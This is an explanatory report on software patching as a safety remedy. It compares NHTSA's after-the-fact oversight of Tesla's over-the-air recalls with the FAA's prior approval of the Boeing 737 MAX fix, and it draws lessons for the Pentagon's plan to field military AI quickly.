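# Tesla over-the-air recalls and the Boeing 737 MAX software fix as precedents for patching military AI

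## Software patches and the two kinds of safety oversight

A software patch is a change a manufacturer makes to the software of a product already in use. Patches correct errors, close security holes and add functions. Computer companies have issued them for decades, and makers of cars, aircraft and weapons now do too, because software controls a growing share of what those machines do. A patch sent to a vehicle wirelessly, without a workshop visit, is called an over-the-air (OTA) update.

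Two US regulators have had to decide how far a patch can repair automation that has already harmed people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees road vehicles, treated several updates to Tesla's driver-assistance software as recalls, the legal process in which a maker reports a safety defect and fixes it free of charge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees civil aviation, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing redesigned a flight-control function that had contributed to two crashes. Armed forces now face a related problem with artificial intelligence. They must decide how much pre-deployment assurance they can skip if engineers can patch fielded systems quickly. Pre-deployment assurance is the analysis, testing and review that give grounds for trusting a system before it enters service.

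### Fielding first and fixing later

In an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told its leaders to put AI tools in operators' hands, gather feedback within days, and keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt." It wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The memo lists certification and test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers," and it lets a monthly board waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The projects range from chatbots for three million personnel to software agents that support "kill chain execution," and the 30-day goal does not distinguish lethal uses from the others.

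The department's buying rules had already moved the same way. The Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for fewer managers overseeing tests and for accepting more risk in exchange for speed, but also promises more testers and better test ranges. In a speech that month, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would buy "the 85% solution" and work toward the rest over time.

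Defense analysts have an older word for part of this approach, "concurrency", which means producing and fielding a system while it is still being developed and tested. Frank Conahan, a senior official at Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told the Senate that analysts measured concurrency by how much operational testing, meaning trials under realistic conditions of use, took place before the decision to start production (Conahan, 1990, *Weapon Systems*). By that measure, a Pentagon report had classed six of 34 major weapon programs as highly concurrent, meaning that little or no operational testing came before that decision.

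The Congressional Budget Office, in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), noted that concurrency can get a weapon into the field sooner, perhaps in time to meet a new threat, and make it less likely to become obsolete early in its life. Concurrency can also lower overhead and keep designers working alongside the people who build the weapon. The drawback is that testing can then reveal faults in equipment the services already own. Conahan's examples included the F/A-18 fighter, which needed expensive retrofits after operational testing, and the B-1B bomber, whose operational testing began three years after the production decision. Costly attempts to fix the bomber's defensive electronics had still not made it perform as intended. In a 2012 report on missile defense, the GAO called producing and fielding systems before development ends a high-risk strategy.

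Patching looks like a safeguard because it reduces the most visible of these costs. Retrofitting a hydraulic line means taking every aircraft out of service and opening it up, whereas a software correction, once written, can be copied to the whole fleet. If late repairs are cheap, finding a fault late matters less, and the case for an extra year of testing weakens.

But this reasoning assumes that the fault will appear before it does serious damage, that someone will diagnose it correctly, and that the correction will work. Being able to copy a fix easily does not help with any of these. Conahan regarded software as the greatest risk in concurrent programs, because a weapon does not work if its software fails. One of his cases was a submarine combat system with about 3.2 million lines of code, which the Navy planned to test operationally two years after delivery of the first unit.

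Fast development does not have to mean less testing. The GAO reported in 2025 that leading companies overlap design and validation to deliver products quickly, and that users test the design throughout. It contrasted this with the Pentagon's habit of setting requirements years ahead and then delivering systems that may already be out of date. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, favors taking more risk in acquisition but warns that reform will fail if it undermines the testing that shows whether new equipment works. The disagreement is therefore only about whether quick updates come with a quick way of checking them or replace checking.

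### Who approves a change to a car or an aircraft

US law contains two quite different answers to the question of who does the checking, and when.

Under self-certification, a carmaker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards if a defect appears. According to NHTSA's handbook for new manufacturers, *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), the agency does not approve or certify any vehicle, and the maker must exercise "reasonable care" when it certifies. NHTSA then tests a sample of new cars, which it buys from dealers as a customer would, choosing models and standards according to risk. A car can meet all the standards and still have a dangerous defect, in which case the maker must notify owners and supply a remedy.

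Under type certification, the regulator must approve an aircraft design, and major changes to it, before anyone may use it. The FAA first sets the "certification basis," the list of rules the design must meet. The applicant then goes through design reviews, engineering tests, and ground and flight tests, and often has to redesign and retest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026) puts the time to certify a new type at five to nine years. The factory and each finished aircraft then need separate approvals.

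The contrast carries over to patches.

| | Patch to a car | Patch to an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve it before release | Nobody outside the company | The FAA, or people to whom the FAA has delegated the task |
| What the maker must show beforehand | Its own certification, where a federal standard covers the update | For a major change, data showing that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules |
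| When the regulator examines it | After release, if evidence points to a defect | Before release, and again if trouble appears in service |
| What the regulator can do about a danger in service | Investigate and seek a recall | Issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the unsafe condition, or ground the aircraft |

Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other design change is major, apart from special categories for matters such as noise. A patch of a few lines can therefore be a major change if it alters how the aircraft flies. For a major change, the applicant must tell the FAA how it showed compliance and examine whatever the change affects, as well as the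 altered code itself.

In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016, NHTSA noted that a manufacturer certifies a car when it is built, but a later software update can substantially change the car's capabilities and so affect the basis for that certification. The agency considered each update a new item of vehicle equipment, subject to its recall powers if the update creates an unreasonable risk. It also believed it already had authority to regulate the safety of updates made after sale. But it could not require its approval before an update was released, and it would have needed a new statute to order an immediate halt to an imminent hazard.

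The 2016 policy discussed adopting the FAA's model of prior approval but did not endorse it. When NHTSA consulted the FAA, the FAA stressed that it deals with a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, whereas carmakers bring out new models constantly. NHTSA added that prior approval would require a large increase in its resources, and that it had no agreed measurements on which to base approval for many automated functions. These practical objections explain why prior approval would be hard to run for cars, but they don't show that cars can safely do without it.

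Prior approval is only as reliable as the examination behind it, and the regulator does not do all of that work itself. In *How Does the FAA Certify Aircraft?*, the FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, but it delegates many certification tasks to qualified people, including teams of the manufacturers' own employees, under its oversight. The 737 MAX went through this process between January 2012 and March 2017 and received an amended certificate that built on the one for the previous 737 generation. FAA experts flight-tested its flight-control system, but the approved design still had the flaw that contributed to two crashes. Later inquiries raised concerns about both delegation and the way the FAA reviews amendments to existing designs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* recounts.

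### Tesla's driver assistance and the 737 MAX

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with a feature that steers within the lane. It is a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale of driving automation, which means that it steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise constantly. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving, in the supervised form that Tesla sells to car owners, is also Level 2, but it does more of the driving, including turns at intersections. Tesla changes both by OTA update. In December 2023 it filed a recall covering about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, and the remedy was a patch. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and on the same day opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate, according to its *Autopilot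 System Driver Controls* (2024).

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that moved the tail's horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. Between the crashes, the 737 MAX stayed in service with a revised emergency procedure for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and lifted the order on November 18, 2020, for reasons summarized in FAA (2020).

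The two cases are useful to compare because regulators exercised oversight at different stages. Tesla could send its patch to customers and answer for the result afterwards, while Boeing needed the FAA's approval before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. Aviation authorities in other countries made their own decisions about the aircraft.

### What it means to say that a patch worked

People who say that a patch has "fixed" a machine may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

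- Was the patch installed?
- Does it remove the known fault?
- Is the whole system now safe enough?

A carmaker can count the vehicles that have installed a wireless update, and over-the-air delivery makes a high count far easier to reach than in a recall that depends on owners booking a workshop visit. But a patch can be installed on every vehicle and still not fix the fault. NHTSA's recall query on Autopilot concerns the known fault, specifically whether drivers who have the new software stay attentive enough to avoid the crashes that led to the recall. Determining that requires tests of the revised system and data from the road, because download figures show only that the software was delivered.

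The safety of the whole system depends on more than fixing the fault that prompted a patch, as the 737 MAX shows. Correcting how MCAS responded to one bad sensor would have fixed the fault that the accidents exposed. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the wider system, they also found a very unlikely failure in the flight control computers that would have required timely action by the pilots, which Boeing fixed in software too. They also found wiring that did not meet the FAA's separation rules, which Boeing had to fix by moving existing wires or routing new ones. A test confined to the accident scenario could have missed both problems.

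Fast delivery mainly helps get a patch installed on every unit. This matters for the Pentagon's 30-day goal because replacing an AI model with a newer one rarely means repairing a single known fault. The new model may behave differently on any task the old one performed, including tasks nobody had complained about. Checking that the new model has reached every unit, or that one old error is gone, leaves most of that behavior unexamined.

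## When a Tesla software update counts as a recall

Tesla sends its cars new software many times a year, and most of these updates are not recalls. An update is part of a recall when it fixes a safety defect or a failure to meet a federal safety standard. The law treats these fixes the same whether they are made wirelessly or in a workshop, and the manufacturer must send the same notices to NHTSA and the owners. Disputes between Tesla and NHTSA over updates have therefore been about whether the old software was unsafe enough to count as defective.

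### From a defect to a recall

The statute defines a defect broadly, to include faults in performance, construction, components and materials. Federal appeals courts interpreted this definition in the 1970s, in a series of cases against General Motors. NHTSA (2016) relied on those rulings in a guidance bulletin on automated safety technology, which does not have the force of law. A part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and it depends on the part's importance and the harm it can do as well as the failure rate. NHTSA does not have to explain why the part fails. If the agency knows the engineering cause, as it may with software, a defect exists even if no car has failed yet.

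Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could have foreseen. A Level 2 driver-assistance system relies on the driver's attention, and drivers can be expected to get distracted. NHTSA warned in the bulletin that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if its design does not account for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take back control. Telling drivers to pay attention in the owner's manual therefore does not by itself rule out such a risk.

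A defect leads to a recall only if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Usually this means that it is likely to cause more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. The threshold is lower for more severe hazards. In a case about carburetors that could start engine fires, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable. For a hazard that severe, it does not matter that nobody has been hurt yet or that failures are becoming rarer.

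NHTSA's staff make a similar trade-off earlier, when they decide whether a problem deserves a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) includes an example of the grid they use, with severity on one side and five levels of frequency on the other. A fault that could kill and gives the driver little or no warning enters the grid's red zone at the second-lowest frequency, while a fault that causes only minor injuries never enters it, however common.

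The maker's duty to act begins with what it knows. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a company must notify NHTSA and owners when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. Read alone, those words might let a company delay simply by not deciding. NHTSA closes that gap by holding, with a 1987 court decision as its authority, that the clock starts when the maker knew or should have known of the defect. From then on the maker has four duties:

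1. It must report to NHTSA within five working days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists what goes into the report, including the number of vehicles, the share that probably have the fault, the risk, and a chronology of the complaints, warranty claims and other events behind the decision.
2. It must write to the owners within 60 days of that report, explaining the fault, the danger and how to get the repair. If the repair is not ready by then, the maker sends an interim letter and a second one later.
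3. It must fix the fault free of charge. The law also allows it to replace the car or refund the price, less depreciation.
4. It must report its progress to NHTSA for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years. Congress set this schedule in 2021, when the existing rule asked for six quarters.

A maker that disagrees with NHTSA can refuse to issue a recall, and forcing one is slow. NHTSA must publish an initial decision and hear from the company and other interested parties before it can make a final decision and order a recall. According to NHTSA's guide for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, the company can then challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof, and need not repair the cars while the case lasts.

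In 2019 NHTSA handled 966 recalls but needed only 88 formal investigations, because carmakers often agreed to act after informal discussions. In January 2021, however, Tesla refused NHTSA's request to recall about 135,000 cars whose touchscreens could go dark, cutting off the backup camera image and the defroster controls. A month later, after NHTSA had started the process of holding a public hearing and going to court, Tesla agreed to replace the processors but still maintained that there was no safety threat.

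### No approval before release

NHTSA does not approve a recall repair before the maker releases it, just as it does not approve other updates. The maker must describe its remedy program in the report but need not include test results showing that the remedy works. The report must include test results only when a vehicle breaches a federal standard, and these are the tests that revealed the breach. NHTSA's recall specialists check that the report is complete, and they review a draft of the letter to owners at least five days before the maker mails it. The agency has no comparable right to examine the software in advance.

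A patch can therefore reach cars long before the recall formalities are over. In 2026 Tesla recalled cars whose rearview image appeared too late to meet the federal rear-visibility standard. Tesla had already released the update when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and it expected to mail the owner letters on July 3. The gap was much longer for a power-steering fault in the Model 3 and Model Y. Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, reports in *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* that Tesla began sending out the update in October 2023, while the recall for the fault has a 2025 number.

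### The emergency-light update of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, NHTSA and Tesla clashed over whether a software update was an improvement or a repair. That August the agency had opened an investigation of Autopilot after Teslas ran into parked emergency vehicles. The investigation covered a dozen crashes that had injured 17 people and killed one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*. In late September, without filing a recall notice, Tesla sent some of its models an update to detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in low light. With Autopilot engaged, a car that detected such lights would alert the driver and change its speed.

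On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla's director of field quality that any manufacturer whose wireless update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must file a recall notice on time. The agency asked which incidents had prompted the update, how Tesla had chosen the models that received it, and why other cars could not receive it. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Tesla had until November 1 to answer or risk civil penalties of up to about $115 million.

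NHTSA's most pointed request was for Tesla to assess whether the timing or outcome of each crash would have been different with the new software running. Either answer would have been awkward for Tesla, because an update that would have prevented crashes would look like a remedy for defective software, and one that would have changed nothing would have left the danger under investigation in place.

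As InsideEVs noted, Tesla could argue that there had never been a safety defect and that it was gradually improving Autopilot, as it had done before. Software companies do add abilities that a product never had, and it would be odd if every improvement to a safety function proved that the previous version was defective. NHTSA also has an interest in avoiding that result, because a maker that expects each improvement to be treated as an admission of a defect may make fewer of them. But if the maker's own description decided the question, any company could escape the recall law by calling its repairs new features. The legal test avoids this problem because it depends on the risk in the cars before the update, whatever the maker calls the change.

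In its letter, NHTSA demanded information but did not rule that the cars were defective. The agency continued its wider investigation, which led to the Autopilot recall of December 2023.

In a separate order, NHTSA told Tesla to explain the nondisclosure agreements signed by owners who were testing its Full Self-Driving software. The agency was concerned that these agreements might hinder its access to safety information. Owner complaints are one of NHTSA's main sources of evidence, and a regulator that acts only after release has little evidence if users don't report problems.

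### Two recalls of Full Self-Driving Beta

In early 2022, Tesla filed recall 22V-037 over a "rolling stop" function in Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of its more ambitious driver-assistance software. The function let a car creep through some all-way stops without halting. The software worked as Tesla had designed it, so the defect was in the design. Tesla fixed it with an update that disabled the function.

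A year later NHTSA objected to a wider set of driving habits. On January 25, 2023, it told Tesla that the Beta raised concerns in four kinds of road situation and asked the company to file a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes them:

- driving or turning through certain intersections when the light had been yellow for some time
- how long the car appeared to stand still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection
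- how the car adjusted its speed in certain zones where the limit changes
- leaving certain turn-only lanes in order to carry straight on

Over the following days, Tesla and the agency met many times to discuss these concerns and Tesla's proposed update. On February 7, Tesla decided to hold what it called a voluntary recall "out of an abundance of caution," while "not concurring" with the agency's analysis. It filed the report on February 15. The recall covered 362,758 vehicles, and Tesla estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

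Tesla's disagreement did not change its obligations. NHTSA uses the term "influenced recall" for a recall that a company conducts after the agency urges it to, during or after an investigation, and the process is the same as for any other recall. The recall law is useful in practice partly because a company can commit to changing its software without first agreeing with the regulator that the software was dangerous.

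The filing contains very little about the patch. Tesla did not report the cause of the defect. In the field for how the remedy differs from the recalled component, it wrote that the new software would improve the maneuvers in question and that software without the remedy lacked the improvements. Tesla gave drivers more detail in its *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*. At a yellow light, the revised software would weigh how hard the car must brake to stop against how long it needs to clear the intersection and how far it will get before the light turns red. It would also respond earlier to speed limit signs. Tesla removed the option to drive a fixed number of miles per hour above the limit, leaving only a percentage, and added a visual warning for when the set speed is more than 50 percent over the detected limit.

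The other two changes are harder to match to the complaint. For stop signs, Tesla altered how the car slows on the approach so that the maneuver would feel "more perceptible and natural," but it did not promise a longer stop in the notes. A car in a turn lane might still go straight, but it would now treat this as a lane change and use its turn signal to warn other drivers. Tesla may have had good engineering reasons for both choices, but the notes give no test results or figures for how often the car misbehaved before and after the change. An outsider could therefore learn what Tesla had altered but not how much safer the cars had become.

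### Patches that NHTSA accepted without a recall

In two investigations that closed in 2026, Tesla changed its software and NHTSA did not seek a recall.

One investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets an owner move the car a short distance with a phone app, usually in a parking lot. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened it on January 6, 2025, and it covered about 2.6 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the feature, the office found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, out of millions of uses. Nobody was hurt. The cars mostly hit parking gates, short posts and neighboring parked cars, often just after setting off, when the user could not see all the way around the vehicle. In two cases, snow had covered the front cameras, the software failed to detect the blockage, and the car drove into a parked vehicle.

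Tesla released six updates during the investigation. Four of them, all in January 2025, improved the detection of blocked cameras. One in February 2025 improved the car's response to moving gates, and one in November added object detections from a second neural network. NHTSA closed the case on April 3, 2026. Electrek reported in *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* that the agency had found the updates adequate. In its closing document, NHTSA recorded the updates but did not call them adequate. It said it closed the case because incidents were rare and the damage was slight.

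The other case was about "phantom braking," in which a car on cruise control or Autopilot slows down suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, with reports on about 25,900 of them. Cars at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Tesla's data partly matched its mid-2021 switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, around the time the investigation opened, the company released two updates aimed at the problem.

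Reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well explain much of the decline, but NHTSA did not attribute it to them. The agency noted that complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including news of its own investigation, so some of the drop may reflect fading attention. NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it, although it tells the public that investigations generally take no more than 12 months. It found no collisions and cited a "low demonstrated hazard" to drivers.

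The number of reports does not explain why these cases ended without a recall. Phantom braking drew reports from nearly 26,000 vehicles and was not recalled, whereas Tesla recalled Full Self-Driving Beta after finding 18 warranty claims that might be relevant. Recorded injuries do not explain the difference either, because the Summon and phantom-braking files contained none and Tesla knew of none in the Beta case. The most likely explanation is how severe the next failure could be. A car that enters an intersection too late can meet crossing traffic at full speed, while a car summoned across a parking lot will probably do only minor damage, such as denting a gate. This fits the legal test, under which a severe hazard can be unreasonable even if very few injuries are expected.

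Phantom braking is the harder case, because sudden slowing on a highway could cause a rear-end crash. Based on experience, NHTSA found that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop, that drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator, and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. That record is fairly persuasive because it covers hundreds of thousands of cars and more than four years without a known crash. It would have been much less persuasive in the spring of 2022, just after the updates went out.

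Whether an update counts as a recall also depends partly on NHTSA's discretion. The agency asked for a recall of the Beta and Tesla gave in, so no court ruled on whether those four behaviors were a safety defect. In the cases it closed, NHTSA stated in both documents that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it can take further action later. In the meantime, Tesla does not have to send owners letters or file progress reports for the updates.

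### The dispute over the word "recall"

Tesla's supporters object to calling an over-the-air update a recall. After the Full Self-Driving Beta recall in February 2023, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, called this use of the word anachronistic. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, reported that a petition by Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt against the usage drew 1,483 signatures in little more than an hour.

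The complaint is partly fair. To most people a recall means taking the car back, so an owner who hears the word may expect a trip to a service center when an overnight update has already fixed the car. A headline about a recall of two million vehicles also reads the same whether the problem is a faulty steering part or a warning light. The procedure can look outdated too. For the Beta recall, Tesla planned to deploy the software within weeks but to send its letters to owners in mid-April, two months after filing.

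NHTSA responded in a statement to Teslarati that a recall notice acknowledges a safety defect, or a violation of a safety rule, however the manufacturer repairs it. Owners need to know about a wireless remedy in case the download fails or the remedy proves inadequate. The agency has since partly accommodated its critics. When Tesla recalled 694,304 vehicles over a tire-pressure warning light, NHTSA's recall listing noted that a wireless update would fix the problem. Teslarati's *NHTSA finally acknowledges Tesla will fix recalls with software updates* reported this with approval.

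A word other than "recall" would do no harm if the duties behind it stayed the same. Those duties are to admit the defect publicly, tell the owners and account for every vehicle. NHTSA has the better argument in holding that they should apply even to a maker that can repair its cars overnight, because downloads do not reach every car. In a Tesla recall of 29,348 vehicles over air bags, NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V843* (2026) shows that all but three had been repaired by the end of 2025, but 81 had still lacked the remedy a year earlier. In the far larger Autopilot recall, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows about 24,000 cars without the remedy two years after Tesla filed. These figures are public because the updates were recalls, which the law required Tesla to report on.

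## The 2023 Autopilot recall and the test of its remedy

The December 2023 Autopilot recall came out of an investigation NHTSA opened after Teslas ran into parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22002), which is a deeper stage. Over the next 18 months NHTSA collected crash data, tested cars and compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. Tesla then patched about two million cars, and NHTSA had to find out whether the patch had made drivers pay more attention.

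### What the crashes had in common

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's two-round review of 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before. For the 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied crash recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras. For the 510 later crashes, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

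The investigators set aside 489 crashes. In 165 of these another vehicle was at fault, and in 131 there was too little information to judge. Another 75 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged, and 37 fell under "other." The remaining 467 formed three groups:

- In 211 frontal crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145 low-traction crashes, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane.
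- In 111 override crashes, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to, and the car drifted off the road.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and they killed 14 people. In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

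The override crashes depended on the cruise control staying on after the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. A driver who didn't notice that Autosteer was off was then in a moving car that nobody was steering. Of the 55 override crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver canceled Autosteer by turning the wheel.

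NHTSA found a mismatch in Autopilot between "weak usage controls and high control authority." Usage controls are the checks and warnings meant to keep a driver attentive. Control authority is, roughly, how much of the driving a system takes on and how firmly. People tend to relax when a system does a lot of the driving, so such a system needs strong checks. The drivers in the frontal crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention monitoring before they crashed.

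A comparison with other carmakers' systems supported this diagnosis. When drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centering while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers use words such as "assist."

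The visibility and braking data show that many drivers were not watching the road. They cannot show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because a collection of crashes leaves out every occasion on which the system braked for a distracted driver. NHTSA did not claim to have compared those crash rates, and it did not need to, because foreseeable misuse that creates an unreasonable risk is enough for a defect under the recall law.

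In the recall report, which NHTSA published, Tesla said it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation while "not concurring" with the agency's analysis. It counted nine warranty claims that might be related. But it conceded NHTSA's central point, that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

### Where the crash reports come from

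Most of the later crashes reached NHTSA through its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* currently requires a company to report a Level 2 crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck. The 30-second window matters for override crashes, because Autosteer is already off when the car hits something.

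NHTSA changed its crash-reporting order partway through the period relevant to judging the Autopilot patch. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, a crash that results only in a vehicle needing a tow must be reported if it involves an automated driving system, but not if it involves a Level 2 system. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized this change and argued that the department should be strengthening the program. The change makes before-and-after comparisons harder because reported Level 2 crashes would fall after June 2025 even if drivers and software stayed the same.

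Tesla can report only the crashes it knows about. Its cars send it crash data automatically, but mostly when an air bag or a similar explosive safety device has fired. NHTSA found that air bags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes reported to the police in 2021. The cars also need cellular coverage and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, some of them severe, that this system had missed.

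Other carmakers have less crash-reporting technology and often learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Tesla can therefore look worse than its competitors partly because it learns of more crashes. NHTSA accepted that raw crash counts are a poor way to compare companies, but concluded that Tesla's better data did not fully explain the difference.

Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an audit the agency began in August 2025 after it noticed numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

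The most serious gap for judging a patch is that companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. They can also ask NHTSA to keep the automation version confidential, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a crashed car was running the old software or the new.

### The five changes in the patch

Tesla began sending out the remedy on or around December 12, 2023. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, cars with a cabin camera and one of the two newest Autopilot computers received it before older cars. The recall did not disable Autosteer on any of them. NHTSA divided the remedy into five parts in a 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009*.

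1. Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk instead of two. With this option on, a driver who cancels Autosteer by turning the wheel also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows sharply enough to be noticed. This could prevent some override crashes, although a driver with less than five seconds to spare would still have to react fast.
2. Away from highways, the car now applies stricter attention checks as it approaches traffic controls such as lights and stop signs. This could prevent frontal crashes at intersections, but it offers less where a truck crosses a road that has no signal. Tesla intends basic Autosteer for controlled-access highways, yet the patch still lets drivers use it elsewhere.
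3. The car monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts. This could prevent frontal crashes involving people who look away as soon as the system takes over. It does little about a driver whose attention fades half an hour later.
4. Drivers lose Autopilot for a week after it has shut itself off three or five times because of inattention, with the number depending on whether a cabin camera is available. The threat could discourage habitual misuse and so reduce frontal crashes. But it affects only people whom the system catches, and the drivers in NHTSA's frontal crashes had met its requirements.
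5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention warnings appear in larger type and higher on the center screen, closer to the driver's line of sight. They too could reduce frontal crashes, provided that the warning comes early enough and the driver is not looking down at a phone.

None of the five deals directly with low-traction crashes, which made up 145 of the 467. A more attentive driver might slow down or switch Autopilot off in heavy rain. But once a car had lost its grip, it generally left the lane almost at once, so a warning about attention would have been of little use by then.

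The patch also left unchanged one of the features that had set Autopilot apart from its competitors. Turning the wheel still cancels Autosteer and, with the single-pull option on, cruise control as well. This makes the car's state clearer but may give drivers another reason not to touch the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in these systems. To earn a good rating under its *Partial automation safeguards*, a system must, among other things, monitor both the driver's gaze and hands and have lane centering that does not discourage the driver from steering.

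### Do stronger warnings change how people drive?

Most of the remedy depends on warnings, so its value depends on how drivers respond to them. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 drivers, all new to partial automation, as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers, from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, examined what the drivers did before, during and after each attention reminder, and in the rarer cases when the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot.

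The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many of them quickly learned the timing of the reminders. They could then respond soon enough to keep a reminder from escalating, and some used this skill to continue whatever was distracting them.

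The warnings did change behavior, but drivers learned how to satisfy the sensor. Touching the wheel at the right moment is evidence of attention only if a distracted driver can't do it too. This fits NHTSA's finding that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements. It also suggests a weakness in the one-week suspension, since penalizing drivers for letting warnings escalate gives them more reason to learn the timing as well as to watch the road.

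Fourteen drivers are too few to estimate how common this is, and the study did not compare the software before and after the recall. A companion study by IIHS and AgeLab researchers came closer to testing the effect of an update by observing three groups of people using Volvo's Pilot Assist across changes in its software. The groups differed somewhat, but IIHS could not say whether the software was the reason. According to IIHS, drivers in all three groups were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else distracting with their hands and eyes when using the system than when driving unassisted.

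IIHS's first safeguard ratings, published in March 2024, do not settle the question for Tesla either. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that both Tesla systems tested were running software from before the December recall. IIHS was optimistic about patches in general because, in each category, at least one system performed well, and it thought a simple software update might fix some of the others. But a system can earn a better rating without evidence that its drivers crash less.

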